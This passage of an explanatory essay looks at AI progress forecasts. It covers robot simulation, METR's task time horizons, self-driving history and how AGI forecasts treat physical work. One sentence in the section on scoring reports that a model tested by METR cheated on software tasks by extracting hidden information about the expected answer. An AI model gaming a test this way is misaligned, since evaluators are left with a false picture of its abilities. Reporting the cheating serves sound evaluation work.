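Whether simulation can replace most physical trials depends on how closely it matches the real world. Jim Fan, a director of AI at Nvidia, names time, wear, safety and resets (putting everything back in place before the next attempt) as the limits on real-world learning, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's DreamDojo is an open source world model for robot training*. A simulation removes all four, but it may leave out things the robot has to cope with. A simulated gear doesn't wear down unless somebody has measured how the real one does, and the motors that overheated during Astra's trials would have kept running in a simulator that ignored heat.

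Contact is the more serious problem, as in Goldberg's example of carrying a glass of water. But even whole-body movements differ between simulation and reality. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Nvidia trained humanoids in simulation to copy athletes' moves, then recorded how the real robots differed and trained a second model to compensate. This reduced errors in following the intended movement by up to 52.7%, according to Tomorrow's World Today's *Robot Replicates Cristiano Ronaldo’s Spin and Kobe Bryant's Jump Shot*. Real trials still mattered, but the researchers used them to correct the simulation's mistakes rather than to teach the whole skill.

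Newer simulators may need less correction. Nvidia's DreamDojo is a world model trained first on 44,000 hours of video filmed from people's point of view, and then on data for a particular robot. Like Genie 3, it needs no hand-written physics, but it may still predict contact wrongly because video doesn't record forces. World Labs' *Real-to-sim-to-real (R2S2R) as a scalable engine for training and evaluating robot policies* (2026) claims that robots learned complex handling tasks with no real-world training data, then worked reliably for hours. World Labs calls these early results, and they concern its own technology. If other laboratories can reproduce them on tasks like inserting a plug, where success depends on contact, physical work could become a much smaller share of a project, and the argument from automated research would become much stronger.

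Agents in 3D games avoid most of these obstacles because the game is already a simulation. Nothing wears out, resets are quick, and the agent practises in the world where it will be tested. Language models can also do more of the work. They wrote Aggarwal and Welleck's games, and they set and marked SIMA 2's practice tasks. The main limits are then the cost of computing and the quality of the tasks and marking. If chat models are useful mainly as tools, game-playing agents should benefit well before household robots do.

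## Comparing rates of progress across text, screens and physical tasks

Forecasts of capable robots are often based on a trend from software. The best-known trend comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, which found that the length of the programming tasks language models can complete has been doubling every few months. If agents in 3D worlds improve at the same speed, even a wide gap between chat and action could close in a few years, but at a fifth of that speed it would take five times as long.

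### How METR computes a time horizon

METR has a collection of over a hundred tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that software can check. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Where it lacks reliable times, it uses estimates.
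2. The model attempts each task six times, using a harness that gives it tools.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time people need.
4. The human time at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of time. If people need time t for a task, h is the horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, then

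P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log₂(h/t))).

Suppose h is two hours and b is 0.6. The model then has a 50% chance of completing a two-hour task, a 65% chance for a one-hour task and a 35% chance for a four-hour task. Its chance reaches 80% only for tasks of about 24 minutes or less, so its horizon at 80% success is much shorter than its horizon at 50%.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish sooner. A model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

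METR finds the trend by plotting the horizons of successive models against their release dates. Its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

### The software trend in 2026

With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) found that models' time horizon doubled every 196 days over the whole period and about every four months among recent models. By 2026 the best horizons exceeded ten hours. METR then warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. It had measured how long humans take on only five of its 31 long tasks, and a model that completes almost everything fails too rarely for METR to estimate the task length at which its success rate drops to 50%.

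METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. The human times for the longest tasks are estimates, so the "week" is less certain than the earlier figures in minutes and hours.

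The models did much worse at work that requires judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Even within one field, the trend may not carry over from test tasks to ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete its researchers' real tasks without help. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting the type of curve METR uses to these figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. The implied doubling time is about five months, close to METR's, but the October horizon is roughly an eighteenth of a 40-hour week. These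 estimates are crude because each curve is fitted to only two points.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam draws a more sceptical conclusion from OpenAI's data. He says that the horizon at 80% success on real tasks grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. That could be true even if the 50% horizon kept pace, because agents' reliability may improve more slowly than their ability to succeed sometimes. Researchers may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would make progress look slower than it is.

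### Screens and cars

METR looked at other fields in a July 2025 study, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* It combined results from existing tests with measurements or estimates of how long people take to do the same tasks.

| Kind of task | Horizon in mid-2025 | Doubling time | Main weakness of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 1.5 to 2 hours | 4 to 7 months | Covers tasks with clear, checkable results |
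| Using a computer through its screen | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar to software | Nearly all the tasks are short |
| Tesla's driver-assistance system | Roughly similar to software | About 20 months | Relies on drivers' reports about one company's cars |
| Handling objects with real robots | No trend | No trend | No comparable series of results |

Computer use was far behind software but improving about as fast. Driving was at a similar level but improving much more slowly. Mathematics contests and science questions were close to software. METR concluded that other fields also show exponential trends, though at very different levels.

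The computer-use figure depends heavily on OSWorld, a set of simple desktop tasks. According to another Epoch AI essay, people took a median of 112 seconds per task and succeeded about 73% of the time, while the best models at the time scored a little over 40%. Those numbers fit a horizon of a minute or two. But a test made up mainly of two-minute tasks can't show how well a model would use a screen all day.

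A horizon is harder to define for driving, because a drive has no natural length. The only way to define one is to measure how far a car goes before its driver has to take over. Drivers differ in how soon they take over, and they may use the system more on easy roads, so changes in their behaviour can be mistaken for changes in the car's ability.

Newer work has mostly varied the test conditions rather than adding physical tasks. *Think Fast* (2026) measured how well models do when they must answer without first writing out their reasoning. Under this condition, the horizon doubled every 246 to 387 days, depending on the kind of task, although the estimates are noisy. This is slower than the usual software trend. It may matter for live games and robots, where there is little time to reason before acting, but the tasks were not physical, so the connection is only suggestive.

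*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), from the group Grid Robotics, attributes the pattern to four advantages that language models have when working with software: the model reads and writes the environment's own text, programs can check the results, training data is plentiful, and developers can easily copy or reset the environment. Computer use replaces text with pixels and clicks, and all four advantages are weaker for physical robots.

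If this explanation is right, agents in 3D games should progress more like computer-use agents than like robots, because games, like computer tasks, require a model to read pixels but are easy to copy and check. But the explanation fits only a handful of fields, and it was proposed after the results in those fields were known.

### A gap in level and a gap in rate

Suppose models can complete software tasks of eight hours, while a second field is 64 times behind, at 7.5 minutes. Since 64 is 2 to the power of 6, the second field is six doublings behind. The time it needs to reach today's software level is

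log₂(64) × doubling time = 6 × doubling time.

At four months per doubling, this takes two years. At twenty months, it takes ten years.

| Time from now | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 20 months |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 7.5 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| 2 years | 8 hours | 17 minutes |
| 5 years | 4,096 hours | 1 hour |
| 10 years | 134 million hours | 8 hours |

A gap in level therefore matters fairly little when both fields improve at the same rate. Computer use was 40 to 100 times behind software, or 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, which is only about two years of progress at four months per doubling. If the field that is behind also improves more slowly, the delay keeps growing, and a small error in the rate matters more than a large error in the starting point. For example, a gap of 128 times instead of 64 would take only four more months to close at the faster rate.

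The figure of 134 million hours is more than 15,000 years, which isn't a sensible length for a task, so we shouldn't expect such a trend to continue for a decade. Trends can also speed up, as the one for software did. For 3D agents, we don't know the level or rate of progress well enough to choose a column.

### Erdil's case against extrapolation

Ege Erdil argues in an essay for Epoch AI that extrapolation works best for tasks AI can already do at a minimal level. For tasks it can't do at all, he thinks forecasters should reason from what those tasks require. A score stuck near zero gives almost no information about when it will rise, and the rise may be sudden.

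His examples are forecasts that predicted later machines from the machines of the day. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson used experts' estimates of how far AI had come in 20 years to project that human-level AI was a century or more away. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could do. It didn't mention programming, mathematics or image generation, all of which became prominent within a decade.

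Erdil instead starts from the brain, as he does in his essay on Moravec's paradox. He thinks AI developers already match its computing power and, for most tasks, the amount of data it learns from, but still lack a good enough learning method. To estimate when they might find one, he assumes the total computing needed for the search is equally likely to lie at any order of magnitude between what the field has used so far, perhaps 10^30 operations, and an upper limit of 10^45. He expects the field's total to grow a thousandfold by 2030, which covers three of the 15 orders of magnitude and gives a 20% chance of finding it by then. He halves this to 10% because his model may be wrong, then says the true chance of human-level AI by 2030 should be well above that, since researchers have shortcuts that evolution lacked.

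The estimate depends almost entirely on the assumption that every order of magnitude is equally likely. It is a useful reminder that a breakthrough is possible, but it is less useful for predicting when one might happen.

Results for 3D agents since he wrote the essay in March 2025 support his criticism of extrapolation. He noted then that robotics had no good benchmark and that AI systems would do very badly on one if it existed. Chat models that year failed almost all of the SIMA Team's game tasks, but in 2026 newer ones completed most of a set of short Minecraft tasks, and Astra reliably moved rigid objects with real robot arms. These results come from different tests, so they can't form a trend line, but anyone who projected slow growth from the early scores would probably have been surprised.

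His alternative is harder to apply to robots because of the data shortage Goldberg describes. Erdil's calculation is too optimistic for a robot that lacks both suitable data and a learning method.

Under Erdil's rule, the way to forecast progress also depends on the physical skill. Agents are now good enough at short game tasks and at moving rigid objects that trends in those skills would be informative if measured consistently. Astra failed all 11 attempts at inserting a plug, so a forecast for that skill should be based on what the skill requires, such as a sense of touch. A household robot needs both kinds of skill, so it won't be useful until the last essential one is good enough.

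### Self-driving cars as a comparison

In 1995 a car built at Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for about 98% of a 2,800-mile trip from Pittsburgh to San Diego, while people worked the pedals. Twenty-five years later, in 2020, Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, opened its driverless taxi service to the general public in Phoenix.

The need for reliability explains much of the delay. A car that needed help on average once an hour, at random moments, would complete about 72% of 20-minute trips without help, which is enough for a good demonstration. To complete 9,999 of every 10,000 trips, it would have to average about 3,300 hours between failures. Getting there from one hour takes nearly 12 doublings, or about four years if each doubling takes four months and almost 20 years if each takes twenty months. It is therefore hard to predict from a 50% horizon when a product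 will be safe enough to sell.

General-purpose robots could face the same long wait, since they also act among people and can do permanent harm. They might need even longer because, as Rivière and Denain (2026) note in *Where Autonomy Works*, handling things is less forgiving than moving around. A robot can be ten centimetres off course when crossing a room but not when grasping a glass. Moving around also involves no contact forces and transfers better from simulation to reality.

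Rivière and Denain assessed 14 tasks in February 2026. All three navigation tasks had at least reached pilot use, while all six household tasks were still in the laboratory or did not work well even there. Driving involves one kind of body and one kind of job, whereas a general robot has to cope with new objects and new requests. They found that developers rarely demonstrate this ability.

There are also reasons to expect some agents to arrive sooner than self-driving cars did. A character in a game can fail one time in ten and still be fun to play with. Rivière and Denain think a home robot that folded laundry and cleaned with more than 90% reliability could find a large market, even at $20,000. Most of the work on those cars also came before large pretrained models, which now give robot developers a better starting point.

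The history of self-driving cars is a good reason not to treat a demonstration as a nearly finished product. But it is a poor basis for predicting when other physical agents will be ready, because we can't tell from one case which delays came from driving itself, which from the technology of the time and which from the demand for safety.

### What a trend line for 3D agents would need

Measuring a trend requires tasks that stay the same while the models change, but models have been reaching high scores on robot tests too quickly for this. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* reports that robot models scored over 90% on the LIBERO test but only about 50% on a version with altered scenes and instructions. Within weeks of Astra's release, a system reached 94% on altered versions. ARC-AGI-3 similarly went from almost impossible to more than half solved in six months. A longer-lasting test would include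 tasks far beyond current agents, such as keeping a kitchen in order for a day, and its owners would keep some of the tasks secret.

Measuring progress also requires keeping the test harness and timing rules the same. Astra's reported scores on RoboDojo range from 22% to 85%, depending on its tools, its instructions and how the researchers ran the test. That range is wider than many differences between generations of models. RoboDojo also pauses while the model computes, and *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites an estimate that RoboDojo's tasks allow 8 to 76 seconds of movement, compared with an average of 55 minutes of computation. Researchers could report paused and live scores separately, since better movement and faster computation are different kinds of progress.

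Measuring how long people take on each task would make the results comparable with METR's. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) notes that few benchmarks report these times. Filming several people doing each task would be cheap, but the times may not reflect how hard the task is for a machine. Tying a shoelace takes a person seconds, yet for many robots it is much harder than walking for an hour. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) raises the same concern and suggests that robotics may need another measure of difficulty. For repetitive jobs, the average time between failures might work better, as it does for cars.

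How an agent's failure rate changes during a task also matters, and a horizon curve can't show it. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of failing per minute on half its tasks and 10% on the other half. In the first ten minutes, 37% of the runs fail, but only 25% of the remaining runs fail in the next ten. The rate falls because most of the runs on the hard tasks have already ended, not because the agent becomes more reliable as it works. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that researchers can separate these two explanations by running the same task many times. An employer would need to know which one applies before leaving a robot alone for a whole shift.

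Finally, someone other than the developer should do the scoring. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the result depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model had cheated, for instance by extracting hidden information about the expected answer. In robotics, models used to judge videos of the robots tend to report success when the evidence is unclear. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* recommends that tests on real robots have a time limit set in advance, a person at the emergency stop and a person to judge the physical result.

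Such a series could be informative within a year. In that time, a horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold, while one that doubles every twenty months grows by about half. Two measurements a year apart would be enough to distinguish these rates, provided each was within a factor of 1.5 of the true value.

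## What AGI forecasts assume about physical tasks

Nobody has such a series of measurements yet, but people already forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI usually means AI that matches people across a wide range of work, and forecasters disagree about whether to include physical work. If robots turned out to be harder to build than expected, some of the forecast dates would move by years, while others would hardly change.

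People in the industry often use the term AGI without saying what it covers. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there". Neither man gave a definition or named a test, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

### Which definitions include a body

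METR has collected several definitions of AGI, including one from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". If desk work accounts for more than half of the economy's value, a system could meet that definition without doing any physical work. In 2023, Google DeepMind proposed a scale that ranks systems by how well they do non-physical tasks. Other definitions set a level of profit, such as $100 billion, which a company could in principle earn from software alone.

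Forecasters need more precise wording because someone must later decide whether the event has happened. Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, has one AGI question that involves a robot and another that doesn't. The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) considered only non-physical work. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) starts with programming. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers about work of every kind, and its *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* compares ways of summarising their answers.

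| Definition | What the system must do | Does it need a body? |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | Converse, resolve ambiguous sentences, do school mathematics, learn one 2D video game | No |
| First general AI system (Metaculus) | Converse with pictures and sound, answer expert questions, write programs, assemble a model car | Yes, for the car |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | Beat strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at a limited cost | No |
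| Automated coder (AI Futures Project) | Be worth more to an AI company than all its human programmers | No |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (AI Futures Project) | Match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | No |
| All tasks, or all occupations (AI Impacts) | Do them better and more cheaply than people | Yes |

### A video game and a model car

The original wording of the "weakly general" question is in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. A single system has to do four things:

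- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversing with both
- score at least 90% on sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where the reader has to work out what "it" means
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten such exams
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the picture and the normal controls, and explore all 24 rooms

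The game requires sight and well-timed jumps, but the player sees the whole of each room from the side and never has to turn a camera or judge depth. The system is allowed the equivalent of just under 100 hours of practice. This limit appears to apply to practice rather than to how long the system takes to choose a move, so chat models might not be held back by the slowness that ruins their play in live games. A system could therefore meet every condition and still be unable to find its way across a 3D room.

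The limit on SAT exams in the training data may be harder to meet than the mathematics requirement, because chat models train on so much of the web that they have probably seen far more than ten. A commercial chatbot that converses well could also fail the Turing test, because a judge could identify it by asking for something its developer has trained it to refuse. Forecasters who apply the wording strictly might give a late date for reasons unrelated to what the system can do.

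Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the Metaculus question on another forecasting site, gives the full criteria for the "first general AI system". The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges can send images and audio and try to expose the machine with difficult questions. It must average 90% on a broad set of expert questions, with at least 75% in every subject, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt. With a suitable robot body, it must also be able to follow written instructions to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent.

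This last clause is easier to satisfy than it sounds because it requires only one demonstration and sets no time limit. A robot that succeeded in only 1% of its attempts would have an 87% chance of at least one success in 200 tries (1 − 0.99^200). Astra's slowness would not disqualify it, although its trouble with inserting a plug suggests that it would fail with small parts. Developers could also train a robot on this one kit. Judges could cite the phrase "general robotic capabilities" to reject such a robot, but the clause does not require a test on a second object.

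### Five years, then four, then three

Metaculus summarises forecasts by their median, the date the community considers equally likely to be too early or too late. In August 2025 the median for Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2027. The median for its *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was about five years later, in July 2032.

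| When Metaculus showed the medians | Weakly general AI | First general AI system | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | April 2027 | July 2032 | 5 years 3 months |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 5 years 8 months |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | 4 years 8 months |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | 4 years 2 months |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 3 years 2 months |

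The gap narrowed from about five years to about four in the changes up to July 2026 because the median date for weakly general AI moved 16 months later, while the median date for the system with the robot moved only three months later. Since both dates moved later, the medians don't show more optimism about the model car. These changes don't support reading the gap as the extra time forecasters allow for robots, or its shrinking as growing confidence in robots.

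Between July and October 2026, both forecast dates moved earlier, by 11 months for weakly general AI and 23 months for the general system. Forecasters could have become more confident in robots, since Astra appeared in September and soon moved objects with real robot arms. They could equally have been responding to Astra's results in programming or conversation, which the general question also covers.

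Even a steady gap between the two forecast dates would not measure the effect of the robot requirement alone, because the questions also differ in their Turing tests, written exams and programming requirements. Requiring several achievements at once also pushes the date later. Suppose a forecaster gives the model car and the harder Turing test each an even chance by 2030. If the two are independent, the chance of both by then is 25%, so the median date for the pair falls after 2030. The limit on SAT exams may also delay the date for weakly general AI, which would make the gap look smaller than the real difference in difficulty.

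The forecasts are also spread out. In October 2026, the middle half of the distribution for the general system ran from March 2028 to October 2036. The middle half for weakly general AI started on 23 September 2026, a date that had already passed, so the community gave about a 25% chance that a system announced by then would turn out to qualify. Some forecasters may have had Astra in mind, and others may not have updated their forecasts.

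Metaculus could measure how much the robot clause changes forecasts by asking the same people the general question twice, once with the model car requirement and once without it.

### Desk work by 2050

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panellists to estimate the chance that most of them would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Those who thought this would happen then gave a date. The institute's definition of AGI requires a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

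The median expert put the chance at 80% and the date at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. These dates all assume that AGI arrives before 2100. For one person holding exactly these views, the overall chance by 2050 would be

0.80 × 0.50 = 40%.

The overall chance would reach 50% only when the conditional chance reached 62.5% (0.50/0.80). That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, which suggests a date of roughly 2057. The medians come from different panellists' answers, so there may be no panellist who holds this combination of views. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting events, also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

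The panel's date for AGI is about 20 years later than the Metaculus date for a system that can build a model car, although the panel's definition requires no physical skill. Leaving out physical tasks therefore doesn't necessarily make a forecast earlier. The two forecasts come from different people, and the panel's definition covers every desk occupation, from tax law to film editing, whereas the Metaculus definition requires a short list of demonstrations. We can't tell from the dates how much of the gap each difference explains, but the physical requirement explains none of it, since it applies only to the earlier date.

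The same panel expects software to progress quickly. The median expert gave an even chance that by 2030 AI would succeed 80% of the time on programming tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The experts, who may be underestimating software progress, still expect about two decades between that milestone and AGI at desk work in general. Their forecast implies that AI lacks a lot besides a body.

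### A date for replacing programmers

The AI Futures Project forecasts a narrower event, the arrival of an automated coder. It defines this as the point when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

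In August the AI Futures Project added a method based on how much AI speeds up a company's programming. Kokotajlo estimated that AI currently makes programming twice as fast, an improvement of 1 over working without it. He thought that this improvement doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to programming 20 times as fast, an improvement of 19. The wait is then

5 × log₂(19/1) ≈ 21 months,

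which leads to about May 2028. If AI currently makes programming only 1.2 times as fast, the calculation takes 33 months, so a much lower starting estimate delays the result by only a year. None of the inputs concerns robots or cameras. If every robotics company closed tomorrow, the estimate would stay the same unless the closures also slowed the building of chip factories or data centres.

These forecasts assume that development proceeds as fast as technically feasible. If a government delayed AGI by slowing training, the delay would not prove Kokotajlo's estimate of the technology wrong.

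His group's later milestone, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, does not require physical skill either. But some desk work depends on vision. An architect checks drawings, a radiologist studies scans, and a film editor notices when an actor's glass changes hands between shots. The models that failed the ActiveVision test would have had trouble with such tasks, so weak perception could delay the milestones in these forecasts even if a lack of physical skill cannot.

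### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts' 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered, included physical work. The researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. They gave the same chance that machines could take over every occupation by 2116.

Both questions cover plumbing and surgery as well as mathematics, so the 69-year difference can't come from one of them leaving out physical work. It is also hard to make sense of, because an occupation consists of tasks, and a machine that does every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation. Perhaps the word "occupation" makes people picture everything a nurse or an electrician does, including small duties that a list of tasks leaves out. Whatever the reason, the wording changed the answer by more years than many forecasters expect AGI to take.

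AI Impacts found that the figure for tasks, which gives the earlier date, has been reported far more widely than the one for occupations, and offers an estimate that combines the two. Combining the figures prevents people from choosing the date they prefer, but it also hides the disagreement between them, which is a good reason to distrust both.

Forecasts about single physical tasks are easier to check. In AI Impacts' first survey, in 2016, researchers expected machines to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker by about 2022, and to write a high-school essay that would earn a high grade by about 2026. Chatbots were writing such essays by 2023, but in 2026 Astra could still fold cloth only slowly and unreliably, so even the researchers had the order wrong. This is a small sample, but it suggests caution about any forecast date for all physical work, even a late one.

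### What slow progress with robots would change

If robots took ten years longer than expected to handle unfamiliar objects well, the forecast date for an automated coder would barely move. The date for AI that can do all remote work would barely move either, provided the problem was with the robots' hands and not with recognising what their cameras show. The date for automating all human labour could move by the full ten years, because it depends on the last task that machines learn. If machines could do every desk job by 2035 and every manual job except wiring old houses by 2045, full automation would still come after 2045.

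A forecaster who expects AGI soon can reply that the order hardly matters, because automated AI research would bring physical skills within a few years. Lifland adjusts his model in this direction by shortening its estimate of the time from an automated coder to later milestones, mainly because AI could also automate the design and production of hardware.

The Metaculus forecasts may reflect the same view. In October 2026, the median forecast for the time between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than people, was 28 months. Counting from September 2027, the median date for weakly general AI, superintelligence would arrive in January 2030, ten months before the median date for a general system that can assemble a model car. But only 357 people had answered the question about superintelligence, compared with about 1,900 for the general system,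 so the two dates may come from different groups of forecasters.

People disagree about how fast automated research would affect the rest of the economy. METR (2025), working with the Forecasting Research Institute, asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters to predict the effects under several hypothetical scenarios. The survey was a pilot, and 18 people are too few to establish a date, but it helps show where people disagree. Some expect automated AI research to transform the economy, and others doubt that the effects would be so dramatic. For robots, much depends on how far simulation can replace testing on real machines.

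Sceptics can object that a definition without physical tasks makes the remaining work look smaller than it is. A system could meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition without being able to change a bandage, cook a meal or repair a pipe. Because only non-physical tasks count, it could also be unable to do the physical part of a mainly non-physical job, such as a scientist's work at the laboratory bench. Announcing at that point that machines had reached general intelligence would mislead anyone who took "general" to mean everything people do.

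The objection is a fair criticism of the label, but it doesn't make the forecast less important. AI that did all desk work well and cheaply would affect a large part of the workforce even if it couldn't do physical work. A definition that includes a physical task can also be easy to meet. One filmed assembly of a model car would satisfy the robot clause on Metaculus, even if the same machine couldn't load a dishwasher. Someone planning a care home's staffing would find a forecast of how reliably robots can lift, wash and dress people more useful than any of these dates.
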